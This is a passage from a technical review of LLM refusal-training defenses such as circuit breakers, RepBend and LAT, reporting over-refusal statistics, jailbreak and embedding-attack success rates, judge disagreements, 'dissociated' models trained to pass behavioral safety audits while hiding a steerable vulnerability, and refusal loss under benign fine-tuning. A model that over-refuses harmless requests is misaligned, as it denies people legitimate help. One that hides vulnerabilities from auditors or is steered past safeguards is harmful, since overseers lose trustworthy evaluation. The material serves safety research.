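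| | Llama-3-8B: attacks | Llama-3-8B: harmless refused | Mistral-7B: attacks | Mistral-7B: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.7 | 40.3 | 46.1 | 13.5 |
| DPO | 5.2 | 55.9 | 16.9 | 59.7 |
| RR | 7.5 | 45.2 | 9.3 | 37.5 |
| MOSR | 8.6 | 25.4 | 12.2 | 21.0 |

MOSR made Llama-3 safer and less prone to over-refusal than the original model. Mistral refused fewer harmless requests with MOSR than with RR, but still more than it did originally. Neither RR nor MOSR changed Qwen2.5-7B's safety or over-refusal much.

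The weighting may not always work for the reason given. The weights in a batch add up to 1, but the published formula divides the loss by the batch size again, so in a batch of four the harmful loss is about a quarter as strong as in RR. The best temperature for Mistral was 4, which makes the weights almost equal. At that setting, the weighting alone lowered refusals on OR-Bench's hard subset from 50.0% to 30.4%, but the success rate of harmful HarmBench requests rose from 11.3% to 26.3%. Both changes look like effects of weaker safety training. The evidence for selective weighting is better on Llama-3, where a temperature of 4 barely reduced refusals (from 74.7% to 70.4%) and a temperature of 1 reduced them to 58.2% with no loss of safety on HarmBench.

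### Harmless wording in harmful examples

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a competing explanation, which attributes these refusals to the safety data. A harmful training example usually contains harmless wording too. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes "Can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model may learn to refuse the harmless phrases as well. Xue and colleagues call these phrases refusal triggers.

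To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless request at three levels, with the third furthest from the original. The researchers used a version of Llama-3-8B from which others had removed the ability to refuse. Before safety training, it refused at most 3.6% of these harmless requests. After safety training that also included benign examples, it refused 71.4% of the requests that had not been reworded, and 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% of those reworded at the first, second and third levels.

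The decline fits the explanation, but the most distant rewordings are also vaguer and sound less suspicious. A request about obtaining documents safely from an office would probably draw fewer refusals from any cautious model. In another test, the everyday prompts that a trained Llama-2 refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than the prompts it answered did. That measurement used the model's later layers, where any two prompts the model is about to refuse may have similar hidden states.

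The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed the benign training data. Xue and colleagues trained the Llama-3 model with either about 22,000 everyday examples or 248 triggers with helpful answers. With the everyday examples, it refused 57.2% of ordinary questions from the Koala dataset. With the triggers, it refused 21.1%, still well above the original 5%. With the second- and third-level rewordings, it refused 54.6% and 60.3%. The model therefore refused the fewest ordinary questions when the benign data closely matched the harmful data. However, training with the triggers also made it somewhat less safe. On one test, it answered 8.0% of harmful requests, compared with 1.4% after training with everyday examples and about 4% with the rewordings.

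One result fits neither explanation well. With the everyday examples, the model refused 95.8% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems, which have little in common with harmful requests in wording or topic. Training had apparently made it refuse almost anything. Chen and colleagues found that harmful examples all change the weights in similar directions, which could help explain this.

The two explanations are otherwise compatible. The safety data determines which requests the model learns to refuse, and the hidden states influence how far that refusal spreads. Contrastive refinement reduced over-refusal without changing the safety data, and matched benign examples reduced it without a loss term on hidden states. This suggests building the retain set for RR and its successors from harmless rewrites of the harmful examples, as *Align in Depth* did.

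### What rerouting costs users

RR's effect on harmless requests has been disputed since its release. On the 500 ordinary WildChat requests that Zou and colleagues used, RR raised Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2%. Within days of the code's release, the research group Confirm Labs published a post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, that reported an increase from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench prompts.

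A reader asked why the two tests gave such different results. The post's author, tbenthompson, then ran both on five models, using 200 WildChat requests.

| | WildChat requests refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B with RR | 9.0% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.0% | 9.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat increase was close to the one that Zou and colleagues had found, so both sides' numbers are credible. The results differ between tests because borderline prompts like OR-Bench's make up only a small part of ordinary use. If RR added 34.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on borderline prompts and nothing on any others, an overall increase of 4 points would mean that about one ordinary request in nine is borderline. The true share may well be lower, since RR probably causes some refusals of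 other requests too.

"Refusal" also means different things in the two tests. tbenthompson read the WildChat requests that at least one model had refused and found that most had little to do with harm. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification. This explains how Claude 3 Opus could refuse more than the RR model on WildChat and far less on OR-Bench. But some of the RR model's new refusals on WildChat resembled those on OR-Bench. When asked for websites with free ebooks, for instance, the original Llama-3 suggested Project Gutenberg, while the RR model refused.

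Another reader thought it acceptable to refuse oddly worded prompts, such as a request for help installing Python "without unauthorized access". tbenthompson replied that a model can appear much harder to attack because it has become more cautious, so tests of defenses should concentrate on prompts near the boundary between harmful and harmless. The RR model also refused someone who had Covid, could barely breathe and wanted treatment "without breaking the law". tbenthompson took this as a sign that the model had begun to react to words like "illegal" and pay less attention to the whole request. A reader objected that such words couldn't fully explain the model's behavior, because it also recognized harmful requests that didn't contain them.

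WildChat gives the better estimate of the average refusal rate for harmless requests, and OR-Bench shows which users are affected, such as the student who asks about meth. The OR-Bench figure is probably closer to the experience of people who often ask about drugs, crime or computer security.

Refusals of borderline prompts also increased in other measurements, but the size of the increase varied widely. On OR-Bench's hard subset, Zhang and colleagues found that RR raised the refusal rate from 65.2% to 74.2% on Llama-3 and from 14.5% to 52.4% on Mistral. The original Llama-3 already refused most of these prompts, which left less room for an increase.

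### A theory of the trade-off

A theoretical result suggests that small changes to hidden states can bring large gains in safety at little cost. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, studied activation steering with a vector of size r. They measure alignment, B, as the probability of a desirable answer minus that of an undesirable one, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Their first theorem gives a lower limit:

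B ≥ tanh( Δλr + artanh(B₀) ).

B₀ is the alignment without steering, and λ relates r to the resulting change in the final hidden state. The theorem assumes that a flat boundary separates the final states for desirable and undesirable answers, and that the change distinguishes them by a margin of at least Δ. If B₀ is −0.5 and Δλ is 1, the limit is 0.42 at r = 1 and 0.90 at r = 2. The limit rises roughly linearly at first and levels off near 1.

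The second theorem concerns helpfulness, meaning the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. It assumes that, for such a question, steering acts as random noise on the model's most probable answers. With high probability, helpfulness is then at most

P₀ / ( P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + k²r²/2) ).

P₀ is the probability of a correct answer without steering, ε is the small combined probability of the less likely answers, k measures the strength of the noise, and α is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the question. With P₀ = 0.8, k = 0.5, α = 1 and ε = 0, the limit is 0.78 at r = 1, 0.73 at r = 2 and 0.57 at r = 4. The loss grows with the square of r, so a small amount of steering lowers the limit only slightly and further increases lower it more.

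Wolf and colleagues found α to be at most 0.5. With that value, the upper limit in this example doesn't fall below 0.8 until r reaches about 2.8, so the theorem doesn't prove that smaller amounts of steering do any damage. The evidence for a quadratic loss comes mainly from experiments on Llama 2 13B and its chat version. As steering increased, the probability of correct answers to MMLU questions fell along a curve of roughly the predicted shape. At r = 2.5, steering had turned alignment from negative to positive with a modest loss of accuracy.

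The theorem doesn't cover over-refusal. Its assumption of random noise applies to questions unrelated to the steered behavior, but borderline prompts are closely related to refusal. A vector that makes the model refuse harmful requests is likely to push borderline prompts consistently toward refusal too. Over-refusal could therefore grow as fast as the gain in safety, even while MMLU scores barely change.

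The result may not carry over to fine-tuning either. Steering adds the same vector to the states of every prompt, whereas fine-tuning can change the states of harmful prompts while barely changing those of other prompts. Wolf and colleagues show that a single step of preference training is equivalent to a small amount of steering. But they note that fine-tuning combines many small steps on several behaviors, so its side effects need not be random, which they consider an advantage for preserving helpfulness. A retain loss or a set of borderline examples can correct side effects as they arise. On Llama-3, MOSR reduced both successful attacks and refusals of harmless requests compared with the original model, which suggests that fine-tuning can sometimes avoid the trade-off.

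## Repeat evaluations by other researchers

Most of the safety figures for RR and its successors come from the methods' developers, who chose the attacks, the judge and the settings. Other reasonable choices can give very different numbers. The dispute over how often RR makes Llama-3 refuse harmless requests, for example, was largely about which prompts each side had used. Other researchers have also repeated tests of safety and general ability, and reproduced only some of the original results.

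### RR and RepBend under the same attacks

Simko and colleagues tested the RR and RepBend versions of Llama-3-8B released by the methods' developers, so faulty retraining can't explain any weak results. They used three kinds of attack with requests from HarmBench. Two optimize the text of the prompt, one with a more powerful method than the other. The third optimizes the input embeddings, which requires running the model on one's own computer.

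Using the HarmBench judge, Simko and colleagues found that ordinary optimized prompts succeeded 2.9% of the time against both RR and RepBend, compared with 31.3% against the original model. The RR result was close to the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues had reported. The more powerful prompts succeeded 13.8% of the time against RR and 11.3% against RepBend, still far below the 52.5% against the original model.

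Attacks using optimized embeddings succeeded against RR much more often than the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues first reported. Simko and colleagues kept the most harmful of RR's six answers to each of 41 requests. The HarmBench judge rated 90.2% of these answers as harmful, but the StrongREJECT grader rated only 29.3% that way. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Llama-3-8B | More powerful prompts: HarmBench | More powerful prompts: StrongREJECT | Embeddings, most harmful of six: HarmBench | Embeddings, most harmful of six: StrongREJECT | Embeddings, average setting: HarmBench | Embeddings, average setting: StrongREJECT |
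|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 90.2 | 77.3 | 53.3 |
| RR | 13.8 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 29.3 | 38.7 | 6.9 |
| RepBend | 11.3 | 6.3 | 73.2 | 39.0 | 24.5 | 8.5 |
| Full triplet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 12.2 | 23.8 | 2.4 |
| Full triplet with hard negatives | 3.8 | 2.5 | 75.6 | 4.9 | 24.4 | 0.5 |

Every method made the model safer according to both judges. Of the two older methods, RepBend looks safer against embedding attacks by the HarmBench judge, while RR looks safer by StrongREJECT. On Mistral-7B, RR has a lower attack success rate than the triplet method by the HarmBench judge (85.4% versus 97.6%) but a higher one by StrongREJECT (41.5% versus 34.1%). The triplet figures come from that method's own developers, so they are not independent, unlike the RR and RepBend figures.

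### Why the judges disagree

The HarmBench judge is a version of Llama 2 13B trained to classify answers as harmful or not. The StrongREJECT grader is a smaller model, based on Gemma 2B, that scores each answer from 0 to 1.

Simko and colleagues think the judges probably disagree because these models often begin to comply and then produce nonsense, and the HarmBench judge tends to label such answers harmful.

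The figures for embedding attacks fit this explanation. The judges differ by only 10 percentage points on the original model, whose answers are usually fluent, but by 61 points on RR and 71 on the triplet version with hard negatives. StrongREJECT's cut-off of 0.5 for a successful attack explains little of these differences, because its average scores rank the models in the same order (81.9 out of 100 for the original, 39.0 for RepBend and 30.6 for RR).

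The HarmBench figure of 90.2% is therefore closer to how often an attacker gets the model to start complying, and the StrongREJECT figure of 29.3% is closer to how often the attacker gets something useful. RR aims to prevent the latter, so the StrongREJECT figure is the fairer measure of the harm it lets through in this test. The HarmBench figure still matters because an attacker who has got past the refusal can keep trying for a better answer.

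Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, raised the attack success rate against the released RR models from 9.6% for Llama-3 and 15.7% for Mistral to 100% in a setting that requires access to the weights. Three models without RR failed just as often. Schwinn and Geisler also used the HarmBench judge, but they checked a random sample of its verdicts by hand. They found one harmless answer labeled harmful and, among 20 answers labeled harmless, three that were harmful, which suggests that the judge did not inflate their result. They allowed several answers to each request, which may have made it easier to find one that stayed readable.

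More elaborate judges also make mistakes. Wertheizer and colleagues combined several automatic checks and sent borderline cases to WildGuard, a model trained to classify harmful requests and answers. Their most accurate combination was right 83.6% of the time on their benchmark. A difference of a few points between two defenses could easily come from the judge's errors, especially if one defense produces more garbled text.

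They also propose reporting a "benign garble rate", the share of the 1,320 harmless prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset that get a garbled answer, because attack success rates and refusal counts can both miss this problem.

### How much the settings matter

Even with a single judge, the comparison between RR and RepBend depends on the attack's settings. With StrongREJECT as the judge, one setting succeeded on five of the 41 requests against RR and one against RepBend, while another succeeded on one against RR and eight against RepBend. Testing only one of these settings could therefore have made either method look clearly better.

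The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. No single setting succeeded on more than 12.2% of requests against RR, and the average was 6.9%. But different settings succeeded on different requests. The 246 attempts produced 17 successes, spread over 12 requests, so the rate rose to 29.3% when only the most harmful of six answers to each request was counted. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can try as often as they like, so 29.3% is more realistic than the average. Simko and colleagues acknowledge that more settings or attempts might also raise the success rate against their own method.

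Chance also affects tests that don't use an attack. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, but many safety tests use only one answer per request. For each of 100 plain harmful requests, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, took the 100 most probable first tokens of the answer and sampled 100 continuations of each. They then looked at the requests for which the most probable first token never led to a harmful answer. At least one other first token led to a harmful answer at least half the time for 34.5% of these requests with Qwen3.8-27B, 53.1% with Gemma-3-12B and 68.1% with Gemma-4-31B.

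These models would rarely choose such openings. Weighted by the probability of each opening, Gemma-4-31B's rate of harmful answers to plain requests was only 3.5%. But a single safe answer is weak evidence of how a model would respond after a different first word, which is where shallow alignment would leave it vulnerable. Repeating the measurement on models trained with RR would be useful, since they are supposed to break off a harmful answer however it begins. The method needs up to 10,000 answers per request, though, which is a serious obstacle.

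### Lost ability that some tests miss

The RepBend paper reported that Llama-3's average score on eight ability tests fell by only 1.2 points. Simko and colleagues found much greater damage in the released model when they looked at tests separately. The table gives scores in percent. TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version and one in which the model writes its own answers.

| Llama-3-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA, choosing | TruthfulQA, writing |
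|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 75.4 | 51.7 | 46.4 |
| RR | 63.6 | 75.4 | 51.6 | 48.2 |
| RepBend | 60.3 | 49.1 | 60.1 | 2.1 |
| Full triplet with hard negatives | 63.4 | 74.9 | 57.3 | 44.6 |

RepBend made the model better at choosing truthful answers but almost unable to write them. Software can score a multiple-choice test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model doesn't have to produce readable text, whereas GSM8K requires a written solution. In one sample answer, the RepBend model started correctly on a problem about ants and bugs in a garden, then collapsed into repeated syllables. The same thing happened with a problem about a hunter who kills wolves and cougars. The hunting problem might somewhat resemble a violent request, but the garden problem has nothing harmful in it.

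Simko and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that training for the defense objective reduced general ability. RepBend's loss function doesn't always cause this drop, since the Mistral-7B version kept its arithmetic score (42.2%, compared with 41.8% originally). The function's distance term has no natural stopping point, so the Llama-3 version may have been trained too long or with unsuitable loss weights.

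An average can hide this kind of damage. If one of eight scores falls by 26 points and the others stay the same, the average falls by only 3.3 points, and gains in the other scores can offset that. Researchers testing these methods should therefore include several tasks that require longer written answers, and report each score.

### Retraining the methods on other models

Released models show how well a method worked for its developers, but other researchers have to retrain a different model to learn whether they can get the same benefit. Assogba and colleagues, whose RR models often answered harmful requests with nonsense, also retrained the same four models with latent adversarial training (LAT). For comparison, they used OpenAI's Moderation API, an external classifier, to filter prompts to the original models. Higher is better for both the safety scores and IFEval, which tests how well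 models follow precise instructions.

| | Safety: original | Safety: RR | Safety: LAT | Safety: input filter | IFEval: original | IFEval: RR | IFEval: LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 83.2 | 91.3 | 82.2 | 65.7 | 46.3 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 87.4 | 99.3 | 84.3 | 81.1 | 35.0 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.3 | 99.8 | 82.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 17.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 86.2 | 79.5 | 78.9 | 80.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

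LAT made Llama-3.1 almost perfectly safe in this test, but the model then failed to follow most of the precise instructions it was given. Its MMLU score fell from 68.2 to 58.7, and its answers to plain harmful requests scored only 31.6 out of 100 for fluency. In the first tests of LAT on Llama-3-8B, MMLU had fallen by only 2.5 points. Training on readable refusals was also supposed to prevent this kind of breakdown. On Qwen, LAT kept the answers fluent and reduced the model's abilities only slightly, but it improved safety less than RR did.

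These results don't show the best that either method can do. Assogba and colleagues were testing their own steering method, and they describe one set of LAT settings for all four models, although LAT is known to depend on the choice of layers and the size of the disturbance. The results do suggest that LAT's settings, like RR's, don't transfer easily to new models.

The external filter was about as effective as RR on the two Gemma models and better on Llama, and it did not affect the model's own abilities. On Llama, even a reminder in each prompt to behave responsibly gave a higher safety score (77.3) than RR. The filter was much weaker against an attack that keeps rewriting its prompts in response to the model's answers, with safety scores between 36 and 39. Like a probe, a filter suits a company that serves the model itself but offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

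### Models built to pass safety tests

All these evaluations depend on finding the right attack. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) examines how much vulnerability could be missed by tests that only observe a model. It defines the "audit gap" as the difference between the safety that such tests can certify and the vulnerability that appears when someone changes the model's internal states or weights.

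They built what they call dissociated models from Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B to show that such a gap is possible. They trained each one to keep refusing harmful requests, but to comply when a particular vector was added to its hidden states at one middle layer. The vector was only 6% as long as the average hidden state there. A KL term kept the model's ordinary predictions close to the original's. Another term moved the hidden state at the end of a harmful request towards that of an openly harmful model, even though the dissociated model would still refuse.

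The researchers first ran two audits without interventions. One measured behavior on 60 plain harmful requests, 15 disguised ones and 25 harmless ones. The dissociated models complied with plain harmful requests no more often than the originals, and answered 96% of the harmless ones. The other used a probe trained on the original model to distinguish refusals from harmful answers, and the probe worked equally well on both versions.

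Next, without using the planted vector, they searched for a vector of the same length that would make each model comply with a given request. The first three rows of the table show the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered.

| | Gemma: original | Gemma: dissociated | Llama: original | Llama: dissociated | Qwen: original | Qwen: dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
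| Targeted vector | 3 | 54 | 9 | 86 | 48 | 82 |
| Random vector of the same length | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS) measures how much safety a model loses for a given amount of interference. For each request, it is

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / ( log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001 ),

where y is the normal answer, y′ is the answer after the researchers add a disturbance δ, and S is a harmlessness score from an automated grader. Suppose the disturbance lowers the harmlessness score by 1.5. If δ has a length of 3, the LVS is about 1.5 / 1.39 = 1.08. If it takes a length of 15 to cause the same drop, the LVS is only 0.54. A model's overall score is the median over requests.

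The dissociated models scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals, although for Qwen the difference measured request by request could be due to chance. A model that already answers harmfully has no safety left to lose and scores near zero, so the score has to be read alongside the model's normal behavior. The score also depends on the typical length of a model's hidden states, so it can't be used to rank models from different families.

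### What passing a behavioral test can certify

Jiang and colleagues conclude that behavioral tests can't certify that a model is internally robust, even when combined with a probe that only reads its states. This holds for the audits they ran, but those audits were fairly easy to pass. They included only fifteen disguised requests, and the Llama model complied with five of them, while the original complied with none. Automatically optimized prompts, which change only the text, succeeded on 52% of requests against that model and 16% against the original. A more thorough behavioral test would probably have raised suspicion.

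The probe was also a weak check because it read the hidden states of the answer, where refusals and harmful answers contain different words, so it would almost certainly distinguish them. At the last token of the request, the dissociated models' states had moved almost all the way to those of the openly harmful model. The researchers note that an auditor wouldn't normally have the harmful model needed to measure this. A developer who had kept the original model could still notice that the states had changed a lot.

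A low attack success rate after refusal fine-tuning or training with a loss on hidden states shows that the tested attacks rarely work. Developers who train on hidden states often also claim that the internal states which produce harmful answers are no longer easy to reach. Two models can behave the same on every tested prompt but differ in how easily these states can be reached, so the claim needs evidence from interventions on hidden states, with random disturbances of the same size as a control. These tests require access to the weights and are most relevant to open models, because anyone who downloads one can intervene in the same way.

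To see whether ordinary models have a similar gap, Jiang and colleagues tested five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 60 harmful requests. The RR version of Llama-3-8B complied with none of them under any intervention. This is encouraging, but there was little room for improvement because the original Llama-3 complied with only one request under the targeted attack and five when the researchers steered its hidden states away from refusal. The interventions were also limited to a small size, unlike the embedding attacks that succeeded against RR. Qwen2.5-7B was the only safety-trained model with a clear weakness in a specific direction. It complied with 16 requests when steered away from refusal and eight when steered in a random direction.

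The dissociated models are artificial, and this small survey can't show how common a large audit gap is in practice. These outside evaluators tested RR, RepBend, LAT and the triplet method only in research versions of open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the methods would perform in a widely used commercial chat service.

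## What remains after further fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a released chat model on their own examples, for instance to answer medical questions or write code in a house style. They usually have no harmful data and don't want to remove the model's refusals, but the extra training can weaken refusals anyway. Cao and colleagues show this with the bank robbery request that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declines. After a short training run on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, the model began to plan the robbery. It still refused after a run of the same length on GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

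If a model refuses fewer harmful requests after further fine-tuning, either it has lost the ability to tell them from harmless ones, or it still can but is less likely to refuse. Developers can't tell which from the refusal rate alone. They have to teach the distinction again if the model has lost it, but otherwise they only need to repair the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

### Which ordinary data weaken refusal

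Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They trained low-rank adapters for each model on five benign datasets with three random seeds, which produced 120 versions. They also fine-tuned all the weights of two models on three of the datasets, which produced another 18. Of the five datasets, Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain varied instructions with written answers, while GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) each contain a single kind of task.

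The researchers counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests that a model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, as it did in 84 of the 138 versions. Across the main experiment's seven models, adapters trained on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, those trained on Dolly in 18, and those trained on Code-Alpaca in 15. Training on arithmetic or medical questions usually had little effect, but training on GSM8K raised the share of harmful requests that OLMo-2-13B answered by 23 to 35 points. Updating all the weights weakened refusal more, and the resulting models answered 41–84% of harmful requests. Results from runs that differed only in their random seed could vary by up to 26 points, so a customer can't assume that a dataset is safe because one earlier run on it went well.

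Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, likewise found that open-ended questions, which tend to have longer answers, were more likely to weaken safety. They propose filtering the data before training. Their method averages a model's states on harmful answers and on refusals, and uses the difference between the two averages as a compliance direction. It then scores each training example by how far it would shift the model along that direction, so a provider can drop the highest-scoring examples.

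### One probe at two positions

To find out what the weakened models had lost, Cao and colleagues fitted linear probes for harmfulness on each original chat model and applied them, unchanged, to every fine-tuned version. This tests whether the original way of reading harmfulness from the model's states still works, whereas a new probe fitted to each version would show only that the states carry the information in some form.

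The researchers read the states at the request's last token and at the chat template's last token, where earlier work had found harmfulness and refusal respectively. At each position they measured

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / spread of the scores,

where the spread is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. Retention is d′ in the fine-tuned model divided by d′ in the original. Suppose the original means are 10 and 0 and the spread is 2, so d′ is 5. In the versions with weakened refusal, the gap between the means at the template's last token fell to a median of 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30. In the example, the gap becomes 5.3, the spread 2.6 and d′ about 2.04. Retention is then 2.04 / 5, or about 0.41, which is the same as 0.53 / 1.30. The median retention that the researchers measured directly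 was 0.38. The figures differ slightly because a median of ratios need not equal the ratio of the medians.

The table gives median retention for versions in which refusal weakened and versions in which it held.

| | Request's last token: weakened | Request's last token: held | Template's last token: weakened | Template's last token: held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
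| Probe refitted to each version | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for the request's length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

After further fine-tuning, the models still represent harmful and harmless requests differently, but this difference affects their responses less. At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 versions, including a Ministral-8B model that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. The states at that token had moved, often by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, but remained separated. At the template's last token, the states for harmful requests moved toward the harmless side, while those for harmless requests stayed in place.

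Fine-tuning inevitably causes some change at the template's last token, because the model computes the first word of every training answer there. The probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, measures this general disturbance. The harmfulness probe kept more of its separation than the length probe when refusal held, but much less when refusal weakened. Refitting the probe recovered part of the loss, so fine-tuning had partly rearranged the information and partly reduced it.

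The harmful and harmless requests in the main test came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from sources the probes had never seen (third row), versions with weakened refusal kept only 0.84 of the separation at the request's last token. The main figures therefore overstate how well recognition of harm survived, but it still survived far better than the signal just before the answer.

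In the original models, the probe at the template's last token also labeled 47–83% of OR-Bench's hardest harmless prompts as harmful. The probe at the request's last token mislabeled only 1–6% of them, but it also detected only 27–51% of unfamiliar harmful requests. The first probe's output thus resembles the model's inclination to refuse, which extends to some harmless questions, such as a student's question about the effects of meth.

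### How closely the change follows refusal

In each of the eight models, retention at the template's last token was lower in every version with weakened refusal than in any version where refusal held. Across all 138 versions, the rank correlation between retention and the rise in harmful answers was −0.87.

The pattern also holds for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's average is 0 for harmless requests and 1 for harmful ones, the harmful requests that weakened models answered had a median of 0.39 at the template's last token, and those they refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the answered requests still had a median of 0.95. The original model's scores were poor predictors of which requests the weakened models would answer, so most of the answered requests were not already borderline in the original model.

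Retention falls early in the runs that end with weakened refusal. After 25 of the 200 training steps, its median was down to 0.50, while the share of harmful requests answered had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. A provider could use retention as a warning that takes little compute, since measuring it requires one pass over each request and no generated answers. The warning works only for comparing versions of the same model, because Qwen3-32B kept 0.57–0.76 of its separation when its refusals weakened, whereas five Gemma versions whose refusals held kept 0.42–0.50.

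Cao and colleagues did not intervene on the hidden states, so their results do not show that the drift causes the extra harmful answers. *DataShield* reports a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, where benign fine-tuning moved the states for harmful prompts considerably along the compliance direction and only slightly along a harmfulness direction. This evidence is also correlational, but *DataShield* defines the two directions differently.

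### What safety training contributed

Even if recognition of harm survives further fine-tuning, the original safety training may not have produced it. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuning six chat models on up to 100 harmful examples nearly eliminated refusals. Probes from the original models still scored a random harmful prompt above a random benign one 75.0–99.5% of the time. But a simple classifier using only the words in a prompt reached about 84%, and the study's base models, as noted earlier, could already make the distinction before any safety training.

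Safety training therefore contributed little to the surviving separation between harmful and benign prompts. It mainly added the connection from recognizing harm to refusing, which further fine-tuning weakens.

The same experiments show that a probe can rank prompts well and still fail as a monitor. Suppose three harmless prompts score 0, 2 and 4, three harmful ones score 8, 10 and 12, and the monitor flags anything above 6. If fine-tuning lowers every score by 7, the harmful prompts score 1, 3 and 5. They still rank above all the harmless ones, which now score −7, −5 and −3, but the monitor flags none of them. In 49 of 72 measurements after training on 100 harmful examples, the original threshold classified at most 60% of prompts correctly. Resetting the threshold with benign prompts alone gave accuracies from 45% to 97%.

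Cao and colleagues had better results with the request's last token. On requests from the same sources as the probe's training data, the original threshold remained at least 97.7% accurate after benign fine-tuning. A company that monitors a model this way should probably read the last token, and should recheck the threshold after each round of training.

The study of harmful fine-tuning also tested whether freezing the layers that matter for refusal would protect the model. To find those layers, the researchers replaced the damaged model's hidden states at one layer with the original model's and identified the depth from which this restored refusals. They then repeated the harmful training with every layer up to that depth frozen. With 18 of its 32 layers frozen, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 1% of harmful requests after training on 100 examples, so the later layers had learned to comply without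 any change in the earlier ones. Responses did become somewhat less harmful according to another classifier, and many included legal or ethical warnings.

Freezing worked better when there was less harmful data. When 5% of the examples in an otherwise ordinary dataset were harmful, the model still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%. Freezing could therefore protect a customer who has overlooked a few bad examples, but not a provider whose customer chooses them deliberately.

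### Keeping training away from the refusal signal

Other defenses let all the layers adapt but restrict the direction in which they change. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, start by finding a small set of directions that control refusal in the original model. They keep the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its hidden states to suit the customer's task. The loss is

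L = L_task + λ · ‖P(h′ − h)‖²,

where h and h′ are a state before and after the edit, and P keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions. Suppose there is one such direction, (0.6, 0.8). An edit of (2, 1) extends 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 units along it, so the penalty before weighting is 4. An edit of (4, −3) is more than twice as long, but it lies at a right angle to the refusal direction and costs nothing. The customer's task can therefore use every other direction freely.

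The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on three benign datasets and used ordinary low-rank adapters for comparison. The table gives percentages, and attack success is averaged over three sets of harmful requests. OpenOrca contains general instructions.

| Training data | Attack success, ordinary adapters | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, ordinary adapters | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
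|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.3 | 4.2 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| MedQA | 35.3 | 4.6 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca | 37.0 | 5.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

RefusalGuard prevented most of the damage and lowered accuracy by about two points. But the damage without it was surprisingly large, given that the same model answered at most 1.4% of harmful requests when Cao and colleagues trained it on GSM8K and MedQA. Differences in training, prompts and grading could all contribute to this discrepancy. Until someone explains it, it is hard to say how much a typical customer would gain from RefusalGuard.

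Another test better isolates the penalty's effect. With λ at 0, the same kind of hidden-state edits led to an attack success rate of 41%. With λ at 0.1 the rate was 12%, and at 0.5 it was 7%, the same as before fine-tuning. As λ increased, the task score fell from 78.1 to 77.2 and then to 74.9.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, replace the penalty with a strict constraint on the weights. Their method, GuardSpace, runs several hundred harmful prompts through the original model and records the inputs to each layer's weight matrices. It then finds the null space of these inputs, meaning the directions in which none of them extends. A matrix P projects onto those directions, and the adapter's two small matrices, B and A, act only on what remains. For an input x, the layer computes

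W′x + BAPx,

where W′ stays fixed. If x is one of the recorded harmful inputs, Px is 0, so the output stays the same whatever B and A learn.

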